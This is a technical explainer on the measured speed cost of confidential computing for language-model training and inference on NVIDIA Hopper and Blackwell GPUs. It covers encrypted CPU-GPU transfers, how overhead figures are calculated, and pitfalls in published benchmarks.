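# The measured performance overhead of confidential AI training and inference

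## What confidential mode protects and how a language model runs on it

Confidential computing is a way to run software on someone else's machine without letting the machine's operator read the data being processed. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but the data must be decrypted before a processor can compute on it, and on an ordinary server whoever controls the operating system can then read it. For a language model, this data includes users' prompts, the generated text and the model's weights, which are the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep all of it in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read.

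Confidential mode reduces speed, and published measurements of the slowdown differ widely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of under 1% on one well-configured GPU. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found that the delay between output tokens (words or fragments of words) could more than double when few users shared the machine. Much of the difference depends on which parts of the machine the protection affects and how often a model uses them.

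### The machine

An AI server has two kinds of processor. The CPU runs the operating system and the serving program, and the GPU does the model's arithmetic. A connection called PCIe joins the CPU to the GPU, and larger servers also use a faster connection, NVIDIA's NVLink, to join the GPUs to each other.

In a confidential virtual machine (VM), the processor encrypts the VM's memory and isolates it from the host, which is the server's own operating system and the hypervisor that manages its VMs. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), encrypts the memory with a key the host never holds and detects tampering. AMD's version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), works on similar principles. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two show similar overheads in benchmarks.

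NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the boundary to the GPU by isolating GPU memory from the host and encrypting traffic between the CPU and GPU. It requires TDX or AMD's equivalent on the CPU. During attestation, which usually happens once at startup, the hardware signs a record of the firmware and software it has loaded, and the customer checks that record before releasing any secrets.

### One request, to the GPU and back

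Suppose a user sends a question to a model running on a single H100, an NVIDIA Hopper-generation GPU. The text arrives in the confidential VM's private memory over an encrypted network connection. The CPU processes the text unencrypted inside the chip but encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules. The serving program converts the text to token numbers, which it must then send to the GPU.

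On an ordinary server, the GPU fetches data from memory by direct memory access, without involving the CPU. It cannot do this in confidential mode because the VM's private memory is closed to outside devices. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the data is transferred instead. Software in the VM encrypts it with a key that the driver and the GPU agreed on at startup, using AES-GCM, a cipher that also attaches a tag to reveal any alteration. The software then puts the encrypted data in a bounce buffer, a stretch of memory that the VM shares with the outside. The host can read only ciphertext there. *PipeLLM* (2024) notes that this encryption is separate from the encryption of the VM's own memory, so the CPU must do a second round of work for every transfer.

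The GPU's copy engine, the unit that moves data in and out, pulls the ciphertext across PCIe, checks the tag, decrypts the data and writes it to a protected region of GPU memory. The model then runs much as it would on any other GPU, with the cores reading unencrypted weights and tokens and writing unencrypted results. A firewall stops the host from reading the protected region over PCIe, and the GPU's compute engines cannot reach memory outside it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested the protection around the H100's control registers by reading all 4.2 million positions from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 still returned a value.

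To return the answer, the copy engine encrypts each output token and places it in the bounce buffer, and the CPU then decrypts it into private memory.

Commands also cross the boundary, but they are protected less uniformly. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its management messages to the GPU but leaves the queue headers readable. Commands to wipe freed GPU memory are signed but not encrypted, so the host can read them but cannot change them undetected. The signals reporting that a wipe has finished are neither signed nor encrypted. The commands that start work on the GPU matter most for speed, but they pass through closed NVIDIA software, so Gu and colleagues could observe which keys the software requests but had to infer the rest. They recommend encrypting more of the metadata and making response times more uniform. Either change would add work to the command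 path, so more complete protection might also be slower.

### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Sources disagree on whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that it is, but their list of encrypted boundaries omits GPU memory. Verma and Drean, of the hosting company Tinfoil, say the data is unencrypted there. Yin and Wang (2026) say the same in *The Serialized Bridge*, a study from the company Phala, and cite Gu and colleagues for the point.

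Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU processes them, and there is little doubt that this is true of Hopper GPUs. The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in the same package as the processor, and the threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, so their work does not establish whether the same is true of Blackwell, the next generation.

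Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts its memory traffic depends on the card. NVIDIA (2025) states in its August 2025 release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips, but the entry for the B200 contains no such statement. This difference makes physical sense because the RTX PRO 6000 uses separate GDDR7 memory chips, whose wiring is presumably easier to tap than connections inside a package. The best interpretation is that the B200 and B300 firewall their memory without encrypting it, while the RTX PRO 6000 does both. Yin and Wang's general description of GPU memory as firewalled rather than encrypted therefore does not hold for the RTX PRO 6000, one of the two Blackwell cards they tested.

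Their speed tests on the B300 mostly fit this reading. A recorded sequence of 96,000 matrix multiplications, working through 6.4 GB of weights, took 0.12% longer in confidential mode. Memory access slowed more in a separate test, to 91% of its normal speed. These were single runs, and large matrix multiplications put little strain on memory, so the timings alone do not rule out memory encryption. NVIDIA's specific wording about the RTX PRO 6000 is stronger evidence.

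### Hopper and Blackwell compared

| | H100, H200 (Hopper) | B200, B300 (Blackwell) | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU-GPU path | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer |
| GPU memory | HBM: fenced off, not encrypted | HBM: fenced off, very probably not encrypted | GDDR7: fenced off and encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | NVLink, unencrypted | NVLink, encrypted | No NVLink |
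| GPUs per confidential VM | One, or all eight | One, or several up to eight | One |

In Hopper's eight-GPU arrangement, called Protected PCIe, one VM receives all eight GPUs and the switches that connect them. Data travels between the GPUs unencrypted, so its protection depends on no other customer sharing the links. Blackwell encrypts the links with dedicated hardware. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, this hardware runs at close to full link speed.

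NVIDIA has quickly raised the number of GPUs a confidential VM can use. In August 2025 it limited each confidential VM on a B200 to one GPU and called the limit temporary. Its later post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists support for up to eight on both the B200 and the B300. Yin and Wang ran separate confidential VMs side by side on one B300 server, which can divide its GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. NVIDIA's packaged design for running containers is stricter. According to its *Release Notes*, a multi-GPU set-up must give every GPU on the machine to a single VM.

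Blackwell hardware can also support TEE-IO, which would give the GPU direct encrypted access to the VM's memory and remove the bounce buffer. TEE-IO needs matching support in the CPU, firmware and drivers.

### How a model answers a request

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, doing a large amount of arithmetic in parallel, and produces the first output token. In decode, it generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Benchmarks report two delays. Time to first token runs from the request's arrival to the first output token and mostly reflects prefill. Time per output token, also called inter-token latency, is the average interval between later tokens and reflects decode.

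A language model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing those tokens every time, serving programs store their intermediate attention results in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token and normally stays in GPU memory, inside the protected boundary, so the GPU can read it without a transfer from the CPU. If the serving program runs short of GPU memory and moves part of the cache to the CPU's memory, that part passes through the bounce buffer on the way out and again on the way back.

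A GPU answering one user at a time would waste most of its capacity, because each decode step reads the model's weights from memory to produce a single token. Serving programs therefore batch requests, so that each step reads the weights once and produces one token for every request in the batch. Concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once, largely sets the batch size. Chrapek and colleagues explain that a larger batch makes each step slower but produces more tokens per second overall.

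The CPU directs this work through kernel launches, each of which is a command to run one GPU function, or kernel. The GPU already holds the kernel's code, so at each launch the CPU supplies the function's arguments and a small description of how to spread the work over the GPU's cores. A single step can take hundreds or thousands of launches. Asad and Grunseid's synthetic decode step took about 181. It had 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, an output layer, and a copy of the chosen token back to the CPU.

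Decoding is thus a loop between the two processors:

1. The CPU sends small updates describing the current batch.
2. It launches the kernels for one pass through the model.
3. The GPU runs them and selects a token for each request.
4. The tokens return to the CPU, which checks whether any answer has finished, admits waiting requests and prepares the next step.

According to Verma and Drean, only a few kilobytes cross between the CPU and GPU per token. The number of crossings, and any waiting they cause, matters more than their size. Serving programs normally shorten the list of commands with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU work that the CPU replays with a single command. They also try to prepare the next step while the GPU is working on the current one.

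### What a training step adds

Training repeats a different loop, often millions of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions, much as in prefill. A backward pass through the layers then calculates how each weight should change, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, a short update adjusts the weights. Training does not generate text token by token as decoding does, so each step gives the GPU long stretches of work.

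When several GPUs train a model together, the CPU still supplies examples and launches kernels, but most of the copying is between the GPUs, which must combine their updates into one at every step. If the model's layers span several GPUs, the GPUs also exchange partial results during the forward and backward passes. On Hopper, the traffic between GPUs is plaintext, while on a B200 or B300 the hardware encrypts all of it.

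### Where the cost should fall

Confidential mode adds no work for the GPU's cores once the weights and tokens are inside the protected boundary. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 1,574 trillion operations per second without protection and 1,570 trillion with it. The extra work happens at the boundary, where whatever crosses has to be encrypted, staged, checked and decrypted. NVIDIA identifies two sources of overhead for inference on Blackwell: the delay in submitting work to the GPU and slower data transfer from CPU to GPU. Models that span several GPUs also have overhead on the links between them.

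The overhead should therefore be smaller when the GPU does more arithmetic per crossing. Processing a long prompt, or running a decode step for hundreds of users, requires a similar number of commands to running a small model for one person, but far more computation. Loading the weights moves a lot of data through the bounce buffer, but only at startup.

The RTX PRO 6000 also encrypts its memory traffic, so it offers a rough check on whether encryption inside the GPU is the main source of overhead, in which case this card should lose the most throughput. Using vLLM, a widely used serving program, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. The two cards ran different builds of vLLM, so the exact gap means little, but its direction is consistent with overhead that arises outside the GPU and takes up a larger share of the running time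 as the GPU gets faster.

When inference runs on a CPU alone, the weights sit in the confidential VM's encrypted memory, and the processor has to decrypt them as it reads them at each step of generating an answer.

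## What an overhead figure means and how benchmarks mislead

Overhead is the speed a workload loses when its operator turns protection on. Benchmarks express it in two main ways, and the same pair of measurements gives a different percentage in each. If a server produces U tokens per second without protection and C tokens per second with it, the loss in throughput is

L = (U − C) / U

The time per token is the inverse of throughput, so it rises by

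R = (U − C) / C = L / (1 − L)

R divides by the smaller rate, so it is always larger than L. The two percentages are close when the slowdown is small but far apart when it is large. Overhead normally means L, unless the writer specifies an increase in latency.

| Loss in throughput (L) | Increase in time per token (R) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 33.3% |
| 33.3% | 50% |
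| 50% | 100% |

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured Mistral-7B on one H100 at 1,458.65 tokens per second without protection and 1,239.26 with it. The abstract reports a 17.7% drop in throughput, but the paper's formula divides the difference by the confidential rate. Relative to the unprotected rate, the drop is 15.0%. The 17.7% figure is still useful because it is how much extra hardware an operator would need to restore the original throughput.

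Asad and Grunseid use "CC tax" for both the ratio of throughputs and the percentage of throughput lost. For vLLM, whose throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, they give a tax of 1.50× and later describe it as about 50%. For SGLang, another serving program, whose throughput fell from 3,828 to 2,513, they give 34.4%. Calculated the same way as SGLang's, vLLM's loss is 33.5%, which is slightly smaller, although the published figures make it look much larger.

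The conversion from added latency to remaining throughput is exact only when both numbers cover the same work. Verma and Drean report one test in which the time between tokens rose by 118%. The formula would put throughput at 46% of its original level, but the server kept 52%. Throughput over a whole run also includes prefill and waiting, which may explain the difference.

### What the protected run is compared with

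The baseline can be a bare-metal machine (one with no hypervisor), an ordinary VM or a VM that already has some protection. Chrapek and colleagues used the first two when running Llama 2 on Intel CPUs. TDX added 5.51–10.68% overhead compared with bare metal, but only 3.02–7.01% compared with an ordinary VM. The ordinary VM added 1.82–5.38% over bare metal. Most cloud customers already rent VMs and incur that VM overhead with or without encryption, so the 3.02–7.01% range is the relevant one for them.

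A benchmark can show no overhead if its baseline is already protected. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that adds application-level checks to a confidential VM with an H200. It reports no inference overhead compared with a confidential VM whose GPU is already in confidential mode. Compared with an ordinary VM and an unprotected GPU, it reports a throughput overhead of 35.0–62.8% and an increase in time between tokens of 35.2–73.9%. These ranges cannot both be relative to the unprotected VM, since a 62.8% loss in throughput would raise the time per token by about 169%. The throughput overhead was probably calculated as a percentage of the confidential rate, which would make the loss relative to the unprotected rate about 26–39%.

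*OpenPcc* (2026), which describes another serving system built on confidential hardware, makes the same distinction more explicitly. Its evaluation separates the overhead the system adds to each request, a single-digit percentage of the GPU's computing time, from the overhead of the underlying hardware protection, though a buyer incurs both.

Most GPU studies turn on two protections at once. In Asad and Grunseid, "CC on" means that the GPU is in confidential mode and the VM is running under TDX. Verma and Drean also switch both together. The measured overhead is therefore the sum of the two, which is the right total for a customer, who has to use both. It does not show how much overhead the GPU setting adds alone. The serving program's CPU work also runs in encrypted memory, and delays there can leave the GPU idle. A third run, in a confidential VM with GPU protection off, would help separate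 the two overheads, but neither study includes one. Even that run would need shared memory for transfers to the GPU.

Software settings are part of the baseline too. Yin and Wang measured 4,104 tokens per second on a B300 in confidential mode after turning off a vLLM feature that prepares the next step while the current one finishes. An unprotected server reached 4,153 with the feature also off and 4,522 with it on, which is the default. Confidential mode was therefore about 1% slower than the first baseline and 9% slower than the second. The 1% figure isolates the effect of protection, but the 9% figure is closer to what an operator gives up, because nobody would turn the feature off on an unprotected server.

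Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead when the two measurements use different models. Asad and Grunseid write that full CUDA graphs and software patches cut the overhead of "the same single-GPU workload" from 35–39% to under 1%, but the higher figures come from Qwen3-8B and the lower one from Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times the size. Larger models tend to lose less anyway. Verma and Drean found an 8% loss for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200 and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Asad and Grunseid provide better evidence for the patches when they report that the patches cut the time per output token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected server.

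Ideally the protected and unprotected runs use the same machine. Asad and Grunseid kept the host, disks and GPUs the same and changed only the protection. Chrapek and colleagues rented two types of Azure machine for their H100 test, one confidential and one not, so their result includes the effect of any other difference between the machines.

### How requests arrive

In a closed-loop test, the load generator keeps a fixed number of requests in progress and sends a new one whenever one finishes. The server works as fast as it can, so a slower server finishes fewer requests. In a fixed-rate test, requests arrive on a schedule. If two servers can both keep up with the schedule, their throughput is the same, even if one has much less spare capacity.

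Yin and Wang's smallest serving loss came from a test that capped the request rate. They sent 1.19 requests per second to the model GPT-OSS-120B on a B300, in a pattern modelled on the industry benchmark MLPerf. Throughput fell 1.1%, from 1,193 to 1,180 tokens per second. Both figures work out to about 1,000 tokens per arriving request, so they mostly reflect the rate at which requests were sent. Yin and Wang point out that the cap hides the overhead. In their uncapped decoding tests, which used other models, the B300 lost between 13.0% and 27.6%.

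Latency measurements are also distorted when requests arrive faster than the server can process them. In Wang and colleagues' fixed-rate test of Mistral-7B, ten requests arrived every second. Without confidential mode, the first token took 280 seconds on average and the full answer took 315. At 28.5 tokens per second, the remaining 35 seconds produced roughly 1,000 tokens per answer. At that length, the server was finishing only about 1.5 requests per second, so requests must have spent most of the 280 seconds in a queue. The reported 21.8% increase in time to first token comes mainly from the queue emptying more slowly, so it is not a good measure of how much confidential mode slows prefill.

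Latency is also an unreliable measure of overhead when a server is near its limit. With 32 requests in progress on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, Wang and colleagues measured a median time to first token of 2.9 seconds without protection and 20.8 seconds with it. Only the confidential server had reached its limit. At 40 and 50 requests, when both servers were close to full, the difference was 9.7%.

The measured overhead also depends on the period over which a test averages its results. Yin and Wang report losses of both 13% and 26% for the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, on one B300. They explain that the settings differed and that the 13% figure covers a whole benchmark run, including startup, while the 26% figure covers only steady running. The steady period is the better guide for a server that runs all day.

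### Stale GPUs and unreliable timers

A GPU can carry a fault from one test into the next. Asad and Grunseid found that running several CUDA contexts (separate working states on the same GPU) at once could leave a confidential GPU in a bad state. The GPU then showed 100% utilization while producing less and drawing more power. In one early run, they measured a 16% loss on a workload whose real overhead was 2%, and they began restarting the machine before every measurement.

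Power draw can help show whether confidential mode caused a slowdown. Power should fall when confidential mode leaves a GPU waiting for the CPU, and in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests it fell from 687 to 543 watts. A slow GPU that draws more power than usual probably has a different problem. However, few benchmarks publish power readings, so readers usually cannot tell whether a stale GPU inflated a result.

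Confidential mode also interferes with the usual way of timing GPU work. A program normally places markers called CUDA events before and after a piece of work, then calls a function that returns the time elapsed between them. According to Asad and Grunseid, this time can be negative in confidential mode. NVIDIA (2025), in its *Secure AI Operations Guide*, marks the function as inaccurate and advises against using it.

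Asad and Grunseid say the restriction is deliberate, because precise timings could help an attacker infer secret data. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the function as unsupported but say a future release might enable it. While it remains unsupported, benchmarks need another clock. Asad and Grunseid used the GPU's global timer or measured throughput by elapsed time.

The bad timers can also slow the model itself. Serving software often has several versions of the same kernel, and a program called an autotuner times them and keeps the fastest. With unreliable timings it may keep a slow one, and the measured overhead of protection will then include that slowdown. NVIDIA reports that FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, now uses the global timer in confidential mode to avoid this. Asad and Grunseid made a similar change, but they report a combined result for their patches,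 so it is unclear how much the autotuner alone had slowed the model.

Confidential mode also restricts profilers, which record what a GPU is doing moment by moment. According to NVIDIA's guide, firewalls block the company's Nsight tools in this mode. Asad and Grunseid could run Nsight Systems, but its GPU tracing turned off automatically. To time individual commands, they had to put the GPU into a debug mode that adds its own overhead, so they used those runs only to find where time was spent and took their main speed figures from separate runs. Yin and Wang inferred the overhead of each CPU-GPU transfer from timings inside the VM, without tracing the driver or the copy engine. Explanations for the slowdown in confidential mode therefore rest on less direct evidence than measurements of its size.

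### Noise and software versions

Overhead is often a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either number can change the overhead a lot. Asad and Grunseid happened to measure one set-up four times. They ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s with 32 concurrent requests, 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens.

| Measurement | Unprotected (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Loss |
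|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, while varying concurrency | 2,571.5 | 2,449.3 | 4.8% |
| Single run, while varying answer length | 2,530.7 | 2,504.0 | 1.1% |
| Median of five runs, first session | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
| Median of five runs, second session | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% |

Between the two single runs, the unprotected rate fell by 1.6% and the confidential rate rose by 2.2%, which cut the apparent loss by three quarters. Asad and Grunseid estimate the noise in a single run at about two percentage points either way and settle on a loss of about 3%. In their deployment advice, however, they use the single run with the smaller loss and put the figure at about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Longer answers clearly reduce the loss, which was 14.4% at 256 tokens, but 3% is the better estimate at 2,048. In another single run, with one request at a time, the confidential server was about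 2% faster than the unprotected one, which is almost certainly noise.

Single runs are common. Verma and Drean generally ran each inference test once per mode. Yin and Wang's main B300 results also come from single runs, on hardware they have since returned, and they say they rely on these results only for large effects. A single run is reasonable evidence for a 26% loss, but their 1.1% result would be too small to interpret even if the request rate had not been capped.

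Averages and medians can also miss the delays that users notice most. If one token in fifty arrives very late, the median interval does not change, but a 500-token answer contains ten long pauses. Wang and colleagues publish averages and medians but no 90th or 99th percentiles. Chrapek and colleagues removed outliers, about 0.64% of samples, from one set of CPU latency plots and attributed them to variability in memory encryption. If that explanation is right, the plots leave out some of the overhead of protection.

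Software versions can matter as much as the hardware. NVIDIA warns in its release notes that version 2.26.2 of NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs, can slow applications by up to 10% in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, and that version 2.26.3 fixes the problem. In its operations guide, NVIDIA recommends version 3.5.0 or later of the encryption library OpenSSL because newer versions encrypt faster. Version differences are especially likely to distort comparisons between GPU generations. Verma and Drean kept the software the same within each pair of runs, but they tested the model Gemma with vLLM 0.21.0 on Hopper and 0.22.0 on a single B300, so some of the difference between the two GPUs could come from vLLM.

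### Who does the measuring

Most of the Blackwell figures come from NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, and from Confidential.ai, Tinfoil and Phala, which sell confidential computing services. Universities produced several of the Hopper and CPU studies, some with industry involvement. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, received support and hardware from Intel, whose processors they tested. Schambach's team includes researchers from TU Dresden, the cloud provider STACKIT and Scontain, whose software their system uses.

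Vendors' commercial interest shows more in their headlines than in their data. Despite its title, Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) presents the same results as Yin and Wang's paper, including losses of up to 27.6%. On its sales page *Confidential LLMs*, Phala promises less than 5% overhead on the H100 and H200, but in Yin and Wang's H200 test, throughput fell from 3,497 to 3,106 tokens per second, a loss of 11%. NVIDIA advertises performance of up to 98% of an unprotected system, but the losses in its table run from 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two of the fourteen throughput results reach 98%.

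Sellers can also benefit from reporting a high overhead. Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil develop software to reduce it, and a high starting figure makes their improvements look better. But Tinfoil incurs the overhead on every token it serves and has little reason to exaggerate it to customers, so its finding that latency can more than double deserves some weight. Published raw rates and test settings are a better reason to trust a result than the tester's identity, because readers can use them to redo the arithmetic and repeat the test.

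### Checking a published figure

1. Find both raw rates and divide the difference by the unprotected one. If the source gives only a latency increase R, the equivalent loss in throughput is R / (1 + R).
2. Identify the baseline: bare metal, an ordinary VM, or a VM that already has some protection. Check whether the test switched on CPU and GPU protection together.
3. Compare the machines, software versions and settings on the two sides. Look also for a faster unprotected configuration that the comparison leaves out.
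4. Find the concurrency, prompt length and answer length. For a fixed-rate test, compare the arrival rate with what the server can finish.
5. Check whether the average includes startup.
6. Look for a restart before each run and a timer other than CUDA events.
7. Count the repeats. A difference of one or two percentage points between single runs is too small to distinguish from noise.
8. For a service with human users, look for 95th or 99th percentile latency as well as the median.
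9. Read the full results table before relying on the headline, particularly when the publisher sells the product or a fix for it.

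## Copying data between CPU and GPU through encrypted staging memory

Every copy between a confidential VM and its GPU passes through the bounce buffer, and a CPU core encrypts or decrypts the data on the way. On recent servers, this cuts the speed of large copies to about a fifth of the unprotected speed on the same hardware. The effect on a language model depends on how much data it moves between the CPU and GPU while answering requests.

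### Why the GPU cannot fetch the data itself

The processor gives each confidential VM its own memory key. An encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller uses that key to encrypt and decrypt all data passing between the CPU and the VM's private memory (Gu et al.). The GPU is an outside device, so the processor does not let it use the key or access that memory. Under TDX, an unauthorized read of private memory returns zeros (Yang and Jog, 2026, *LÆGIS*).

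The VM must therefore set aside some memory that outside devices can read. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) identifies the Linux function that converts a private page of memory into a shared one. The function changes the page's attributes so that reads and writes bypass the memory-encryption engine. The host can also read the page, so software must encrypt the data before putting it there.

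A copy to the GPU starts when the program calls a function in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The CUDA library detects confidential mode, so the program needs no changes. A CPU core encrypts the data and writes the ciphertext directly into the shared buffer, and the GPU's copy engine reads and decrypts it. For copies back to the CPU, the copy engine encrypts the data and a CPU core decrypts it. The copy engine has its own AES hardware, but the CPU has no separate engine for AES-GCM. Its cores have to run the calculation, using instructions that speed it up, so the CPU does most of the added work.

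AES-GCM also needs an initialization vector (IV), a number that never repeats under the same key. According to *PipeLLM*, the CPU and GPU agree on a starting value and each add one after every transfer, so they never have to send the IV. If the host replays an old message, the GPU tries to decrypt it with a newer IV and the tag check fails. But both sides must handle transfers in the same order, which makes it harder to encrypt them in parallel or in advance.

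### Linux's buffer or the driver's

Linux has a general-purpose staging area, called SWIOTLB, for devices that cannot reach a program's memory. Asad and Grunseid traced the copies on a B200 and found that the GPU does not use it. The kernel's SWIOTLB tracepoint, which records each use of the buffer, fired for virtual disk and network traffic but never for the GPU. Verma and Drean, however, give SWIOTLB as an example of staging memory for the encrypted data.

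They also attached a probe to the OpenSSL decryption function that NVIDIA's software calls. While 8.25 GiB moved from the GPU to the CPU, the probe recorded 17,505 calls covering 8.44 GiB, or about 517 KB per call. They say this matches the size of the driver's own bounce buffers. An older NVIDIA post on the H100 is consistent with this and describes the driver inside the VM moving data through a buffer in shared system memory. The tracing covers only one machine and one driver version, but it is the only direct evidence of which buffer the copies use. It also suggests that enlarging Linux's buffer would not speed up GPU copies.

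### Fixed cost and cost per byte

Each copy takes a fixed amount of time plus an amount that grows with its size. Asad and Grunseid measured the transfer rate for six copy sizes with confidential mode on. Dividing each size by its rate gives the time per copy.

| Size of copy | Rate (GB/s) | Time per copy | Share of one core spent on encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 | 32 µs | 9% |
| 64 KB | 1.86 | 35 µs | 9% |
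| 256 KB | 4.93 | 53 µs | 28% |
| 1 MB | 7.21 | 145 µs | 50% |
| 16 MB | 9.41 | 1.8 ms | 75% |
| 64 MB | 9.64 | 7.0 ms | 77% |

A simple formula reproduces all six times to within about 8%, where n is the number of bytes:

time ≈ 30 µs + n / (9.7 GB/s)

The fixed and size-dependent parts of the copy time are equal at about 290 KB. Below that size, the fixed part accounts for most of the time, so a 64 KB copy takes hardly longer than a 4 KB one. Above it, the time rises almost in proportion to the size.

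Asad and Grunseid attribute the fixed overhead to 3 to 6 microseconds of preparation for the cipher. This seems to be only a small part of it, because in their table encryption occupied just 9% of a core during the smallest copies. The other 28 microseconds or so presumably go to the driver's remaining work, submitting the copy command and waiting for the GPU.

Each copy takes some fixed time even without protection. Yin and Wang timed 32-byte copies from a B300 to the CPU at 17 microseconds unprotected and 40 in confidential mode, so protection added about 23. They also inferred a much higher figure, 330 microseconds per copy, from the behaviour of vLLM. The calls behind that estimate also allocate memory, so 40 microseconds is the better figure for a plain small copy. Small copies matter mainly when decoding has to wait for them.

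### Bandwidth on large copies

Yin and Wang found that confidential mode slowed large copies from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s on a B300 and from 55.3 to 10.0 GB/s on an H200. In the reverse direction, speeds fell from 57.4 to 12.1 GB/s on the B300 and from 55.1 to 10.4 GB/s on the H200. The RTX PRO 6000 reached 11.5 to 11.7 GB/s in confidential mode. The three GPUs are quite different but reached nearly the same speed in this mode, which suggests that the limit lies outside the GPU.

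Older H100 results are lower. *PipeLLM* reports 55.3 GB/s unprotected and 5.8 GB/s in confidential mode, and Yang and colleagues measured 3.03 GB/s in confidential mode. The CPUs probably explain much of the difference between the two confidential-mode results. Yang and colleagues fixed their processor at 2.1 GHz to keep their measurements stable. The *PipeLLM* server ran at 4.1 GHz, nearly twice that speed, and its copies were nearly twice as fast.

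Newer encryption software may account for some of the later improvement. The OpenSSL versions that NVIDIA recommends use AVX-512 vector instructions, which help most on systems that use bounce buffers. An old H100 measurement is therefore a poor guide to how fast the same GPU would copy data in a newer server.

Asad and Grunseid also report a second result for their B200, 3.5 GB/s against 51.6 GB/s unprotected. They don't explain why it is so far below the 9.6 GB/s in their sweep. The type of CPU memory could make that much difference, as the tests of pinned memory below show.

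### Why more streams and threads do not help

CUDA programs normally speed up copying by running several copies at once in separate streams, which are queues of GPU work that can overlap. In confidential mode, streams in the same CUDA context no longer overlap. Yin and Wang found that a test program on an RTX PRO 6000 stayed at about 5 GB/s however many streams it used. On the B300, sending 32-byte copies through sixteen streams instead of one cut the time per copy from 40 to 39 microseconds in confidential mode, and from 17 to 13 without it. An H200 in confidential mode showed a similarly small drop, from 35 to 34 microseconds.

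Extra CPU threads can slow copying to the GPU. With one context on a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB/s with one or four threads, 7.8 GB/s with eight and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. They explain that each GPU's secure session runs on a single core in the current software.

Adding contexts increased the total copy speed on the RTX PRO 6000 from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24 in Yin and Wang's tests. This sevenfold gain is partly due to a slow starting point. A single context on the same card reached more than 11 GB/s in their test of sustained copying, and the gain over that speed is about threefold. Several processes sharing the B300 reached 34.2 GB/s to the GPU and 40.0 GB/s back, or 62% and 70% of the unprotected speeds.

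NVIDIA's first release notes for confidential mode on Hopper capped the number of contexts at 18. Yin and Wang quote later NVIDIA guidance that the limit comes from the number of secure copy channels the GPU's copy engines support. In their tests, creating eight contexts took 5.2 seconds, so a program has to open them in advance and keep them open. Running several contexts at once also left Asad and Grunseid's GPU in a bad state between tests.

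### What limits the speed

Yin and Wang tested whether encryption on the CPU limits copy speed. Turning off the processor's basic AES instructions in OpenSSL cut the combined speed of copying in both directions from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, so the CPU's encryption affects copy speed. Turning off only the newer instructions that encrypt several blocks at a time cut it by 3.4%. They conclude that the secure copy channels and the work of setting up each transfer limit the speed more than the cipher does.

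This conclusion is well supported for 40 GB/s, but that is far more than one context reached in their other tests, so the experiment probably used several. For a single context, other evidence points to the cipher:

- In Asad and Grunseid's largest copies, encryption kept a core busy 77% of the time.
- Yang and colleagues measured AES-GCM on one core at 3.36 GB/s, only slightly faster than their copies.
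- The system in *PipeLLM*, which encrypts data before the GPU needs it, raised the limit on an H100 to about 40 GB/s while running ordinary serving programs, which normally use one context.

Copy speed appears to have two limits. A single context copies about as fast as one core can encrypt, which is around 10 GB/s on recent servers. When software spreads the encryption over several contexts or does it in advance, the speed rises to 35–40 GB/s but no higher. None of these studies traced the copy engine closely enough to identify the cause of the second limit.

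### Pinned and pageable memory

A program's memory is normally pageable, which means the operating system can move it or write it to disk. A program can also allocate pinned memory, which stays in one place so that the GPU can read it directly. Pinned memory is the standard choice for fast copies because the driver must first copy pageable data into its own pinned buffer.

In confidential mode the GPU cannot fetch directly from either kind, and the usual order reverses. Verma and Drean measured both on a B300:

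| Memory | Unprotected | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Pageable | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

Turning protection on would realistically slow large copies from 55.7 to 15.0 GB/s, a loss of 73%, because an unprotected server would use pinned memory for them. Pageable memory keeps 78% of its unprotected speed, but that percentage understates the loss an operator would see. Verma and Drean found a similar drop for pinned memory on Hopper, to about 18% of its unprotected speed.

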